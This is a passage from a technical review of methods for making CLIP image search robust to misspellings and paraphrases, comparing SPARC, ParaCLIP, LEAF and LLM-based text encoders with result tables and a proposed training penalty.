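SPARC has the highest recall in every row, and it beats full retraining with a fraction of the compute. But the edits lower recall by about the same amount in all three columns, a little over 10 percentage points on COCO and 17 to 18 on Flickr30k. SPARC mainly improves search for all queries, edited or not. Its relative loss is somewhat smaller, since it keeps 73% of its recall on the edited COCO queries and the original CLIP keeps 66%.

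The training data may explain much of the gain on intact queries. Mao and colleagues trained a separate network for each dataset, using captions and images from that dataset, while the original CLIP had no such training. These results don't show how well a network trained on COCO would work on other images, such as holiday photographs.

The average for edited queries covers 60 test conditions. Thirty of them change characters, 25 change words and only five rephrase the whole sentence, so a method could do well on this average and still handle paraphrases badly.

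With a quarter of the words deleted, SPARC raised CLIP's recall@1 on COCO from 19.6% to 27.6%. With three quarters deleted, it raised recall@1 only from 2.4% to 4.3%. At that level, the umbrella query would have two words left, and they could be "a" and "the". No correction can recover what the user wanted from such a query, so a low score there is weak evidence of poor robustness.

### Training on paraphrases

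Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2024) created ParaCLIP by retraining only CLIP's text encoder, using captions that a language model had reworded (*Fine-tuning CLIP Text Encoders with Two-step Paraphrasing*). The image encoder stays fixed, so stored image vectors remain valid.

The captions come from the web and often contain product codes, file extensions and stray punctuation. The language model first rewrites each caption in plain language. It then paraphrases that version, avoiding the words already used where possible, so that "reversible", for example, becomes "can be flipped over". ChatGPT wrote the first 300,000 paraphrases, and a smaller model trained on these helped expand the dataset to five million examples, each with an image, its caption and two paraphrases.

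The loss has three parts, each built like CLIP's own loss. One matches images with the second paraphrases, another matches captions with the first paraphrases, and the third matches the two paraphrases with each other. The last two parts directly compare texts with each other, which CLIP's original training never did.

Kim and colleagues measured stability with a benchmark that Cheng and colleagues published in 2024. It has 4,155 queries, each with one paraphrase written by GPT-3 and checked by people. The main score is average overlap, the mean of overlap@1 through overlap@10. The image collection is the COCO 2017 validation set, and the last column gives recall@5 in ordinary COCO image search. All values are percentages, before and after the paraphrase training.

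| Starting model | Average overlap | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.2 → 72.2 | 54.8 → 58.8 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs | 67.6 → 71.3 | 59.4 → 59.4 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | 70.6 → 73.2 | 64.8 → 63.3 |
| OpenCLIP with RoBERTa text encoder | 72.5 → 74.5 | 62.6 → 62.0 |
| LaCLIP | 69.9 → 73.5 | 55.5 → 58.0 |

Stability improved for every model, by 2.0 to 5.0 points. (The paper's abstract gives the largest gain in average overlap as 2.0%, but the results show 5.0. The 2.0 is the RoBERTa model's gain.) Ordinary search improved for the two models with the weakest recall, but the strongest lost 1.5 points. Kim and colleagues suspect this loss came from their batch size, which they could raise only to about 3,000, compared with over 32,000 for CLIP.

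The rankings are still far from stable after the training. Kim and colleagues also report the Jaccard similarity of the two top tens, which is the number of images in both lists divided by the number in either. For CLIP, it rose from 57.7% to 63.3%. Two lists of ten with Jaccard similarity J have an overlap@10 of 2J/(1 + J), and the average overlap across queries is at most the value this formula gives for the average J. A paraphrase therefore replaced at least 2.7 of the first ten images on average before the training and at least 2.2 after it. Even with the best model in the table, a paraphrase replaced at least two images on average.

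LaCLIP, introduced by Fan and colleagues, pairs images with reworded captions from the start of training. Its average overlap is higher than that of OpenCLIP trained on the same 400 million pairs (69.9% against 67.6%), but its recall@5 is lower (55.5% against 59.4%). Retraining the text encoder after initial training takes much less compute, and the two methods can be combined, as the last row of the table shows.

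Kim and colleagues also trained versions of CLIP with only some parts of the loss, to find out which parts matter:

| Additional training | Average overlap | Recall@5 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.2 | 54.8 | 63.4 |
| images with original captions | 68.9 | 58.0 | 63.7 |
| images with captions and both paraphrases | 71.3 | 58.8 | 64.1 |
| texts with texts only | 70.5 | 51.8 | 56.7 |
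| ParaCLIP | 72.2 | 58.8 | 63.5 |

Further training on ordinary captions, without any paraphrases, produced most of CLIP's gain in recall and about a third of its gain in stability. Pairing the paraphrases with images, without ever comparing two texts, achieved 4.1 of the 5.0 points gained in stability. Different wordings apparently end up close together when they must all match the same picture and differ from the same thousands of other pictures, even though no part of the loss directly rewards similarity between texts.

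The encoder in the fourth row was trained on texts alone. This moved the paraphrases closer together, but it also moved the text embeddings away from the images, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by almost seven points. A text encoder needs image–text pairs during this training to stay useful for search.

ParaCLIP's training may have another drawback, which these scores would only partly show. If the language model leaves out a detail when it rewords a caption, the encoder learns to ignore that detail, and the five million examples are too many to check by hand. Accuracy rose by about one point on each of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' tests of relations and attributes, so there is no sign of serious damage, but CLIP's original accuracy was low on both.

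All the stability tests used paraphrases. The training matches noisy captions with cleaned ones, so it may also make the encoder less sensitive to punctuation. But measuring that would take a separate test with full stops and typing errors.

### Training on harmful typing errors

LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), the method in *Robustness in Both Domains*, retrains the text encoder on misspelled captions. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the minimum number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

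Let $f_0$ be the original text encoder, $f_\theta$ the encoder in training, and $S_i$ a caption. LEAF's objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{S_i'}\;\lVert f_0(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\rVert^2$$

where $S_i'$ ranges over the allowed versions of the caption within k character changes. For each caption, an algorithm looks for the change that moves the embedding furthest from the original one. Training then moves the embedding of the damaged caption back towards the embedding that the old encoder gave to the correct caption. Since the old embeddings are the target, the new text encoder can work with the old image encoder and its stored vectors.

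Finding the most harmful change would be slow, because the encoder would have to process every possible misspelling. LEAF instead tries 50 random positions, then 50 random characters at the most harmful position. On the smallest CLIP model, this took 3.2 seconds per batch of 128 captions, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough search. The resulting encoder was almost as robust. The full training used 80,000 captions 30 times each, so at these speeds the search alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF and 26 days with the thorough method. Larger models would take longer.

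The main result is on AG-News, a collection of news texts in four topics. Each topic is represented by one image, and the model assigns a text to the topic with the closest image. Under an attack that changes one character, accuracy with CLIP ViT-L/14 rose from 44.5% to 63.3% (63.2% in the results table). Both figures come from models whose image encoder had been separately trained to resist changes to pixels. Accuracy also rose with CLIP's ordinary image encoder, from 44.7% to 60.1%, so the gain comes from the text encoder.

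Image search is the more relevant test. The attack changed one or two characters in each of 1,000 COCO queries to bring the query closer to an unrelated text. The table gives recall@1 in percent for the ordinary models and the versions with both encoders retrained.

| Model | Original queries | One character changed | Two characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 49.1 → 48.7 | 37.3 → 45.1 | 30.7 → 40.2 |
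| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 58.6 → 56.8 | 47.8 → 53.0 | 39.3 → 49.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 60.6 → 56.0 | 47.9 → 52.3 | 37.5 → 48.7 |

With two changed characters, recall rose by about ten points on average. On correct queries, it fell by 0.4, 1.8 and 4.7 points. For a search engine with few misspelled queries, the 4.7-point loss, for ViT-g/14, could well outweigh the gain. If recall on misspelled queries rose by 4.4 points, as it did under the one-character attack, the gain would offset this model's loss only if about half of all queries contained an error.

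Some of the loss probably comes from the image encoder. Replacing only the text encoder of ViT-g/14 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 77.8% to 76.3%, while replacing only the image encoder lowered it to 73.8%. For ViT-L/14, replacing the text encoder did more damage, lowering accuracy from 76.4% to 73.4%, compared with 74.7% for the image encoder. Someone who cares only about misspelled queries could replace the text encoder and keep the ordinary image encoder, but the retrieval table doesn't include that combination.

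The rule against new English words, which excludes edits such as "bear" to "beer", reduces the loss of ImageNet accuracy. For the ViT-L/14 model with the robust image encoder, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5% without the rule, as the embeddings of different class names moved closer together, but only to 72.6% with it. However, the rule slightly lowers accuracy under attack on AG-News, from 66.3% to 63.2%.

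The rule may also exclude harmless edits, because it accepts an edited caption only if it contains fewer English words than the original. Adding a full stop leaves every word intact, so LEAF would never train on that edit unless the word-counting program treats "beach." as a non-word. The models may still have become less sensitive to full stops, but they were trained mainly on edits that break words.

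Training on random edits gives much of the benefit without a search for harmful ones. When the algorithm tried only one random change per caption, accuracy under attack rose by 9.9 points on AG-News, compared with 18.7 for the full method, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 74.7%. Random misspellings may therefore be the better training data for a search engine whose users make ordinary typing errors.

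An attacker can still disrupt the rankings of a more stable encoder. When one character of a COCO caption was changed to move its embedding as far as possible, the average cosine similarity between the new and original embeddings was 0.56 for the ordinary ViT-L/14 text encoder and 0.87 for LEAF's. LEAF's value is a cosine distance of 0.13, and in the simple model of a million images, a distance of 0.05 is enough to replace more than half of the top ten.

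*Robustness in Both Domains* tested only character changes, leaving out synonym attacks because they often change the meaning. Tran and Rossetto's experiment is the better evidence on other kinds of edits. In it, a model of this type was one of the two most stable.

### A language model as the text encoder

The most computationally demanding remedy replaces the text encoder with a large language model trained on far more text than CLIP's captions contain. LLM2CLIP, the method behind the EVA02-L14 model in Tran and Rossetto's experiment, does this with a version of Llama 3. A language model normally learns to predict the next word, which does not specifically train it to represent the meaning of a whole sentence in one vector. Huang and colleagues therefore first train it to match different captions of the same image, then connect it to an image encoder.

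The text encoder then has 8 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 16 gigabytes, compared with about 0.13 gigabytes for the text encoder of the original base-size CLIP. The larger encoder runs only once per query, since the image vectors are already stored, but it needs a large GPU, while the small one can run on an ordinary processor. A search engine that switches to such a model also has to recompute the vectors for its whole collection.

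The results for EVA02-L14 don't show how much the language model itself contributes to stability. Kim and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison on a smaller scale. Two of their OpenCLIP models have the same type of image encoder and the same two billion training pairs. One text encoder started from random values and the other from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Before any paraphrase training, they compared as follows, in percent:

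| Measure | Random start | RoBERTa start |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap under paraphrase | 70.6 | 72.5 |
| Recall@5, COCO image search | 64.8 | 62.6 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| Accuracy on relations (guessing gives 50) | 45.0 | 35.6 |

The language model made rankings slightly more stable, but the other three scores fell. These losses may be avoidable. Cheng and colleagues, who built the paraphrase benchmark, also started from a language model and report more similar rankings for paraphrases, with about the same accuracy as CLIP. A result for RoBERTa also may not apply to a model as large as Llama 3.

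A language model used as the text encoder also comes with its own tokeniser, which often keeps capitals. A developer who adopts one to handle paraphrases better may have to start lowercasing queries so that capitalisation doesn't change the rankings.

### Penalising instability directly

LEAF and ParaCLIP pull the embeddings of two wordings together, which should make their image rankings more similar. A more direct method would add a measure of ranking instability to the training loss, but this proposal has no reported test. SPARC comes closest by penalizing any reduction in the right image's lead, but it compares the same query before and after the correction rather than two wordings of it.

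The brittleness index would be a poor choice for such a penalty, because training could lower it by making the encoder worse. If, after training, a full stop moved the query ten times as far as before and made the user's results twice as unstable, the index would fall.

Instability itself is hard to use because a ranking changes in jumps. A tiny adjustment to the encoder usually leaves the order as it was, so it gives training no direction in which to improve. The changes in the images' scores are smoother. If an edit shifts the query by δ, and C is the covariance matrix of the image embeddings, which records how they vary across the collection, then the variance of the score changes is

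$$\delta^{\top}C\,\delta$$

This penalty would concentrate training on the movements that reorder images, unlike the squared length of δ, which LEAF's objective resembles. Training would still need the usual image–text loss, because an encoder that gave every query the same vector would reduce the penalty to zero.
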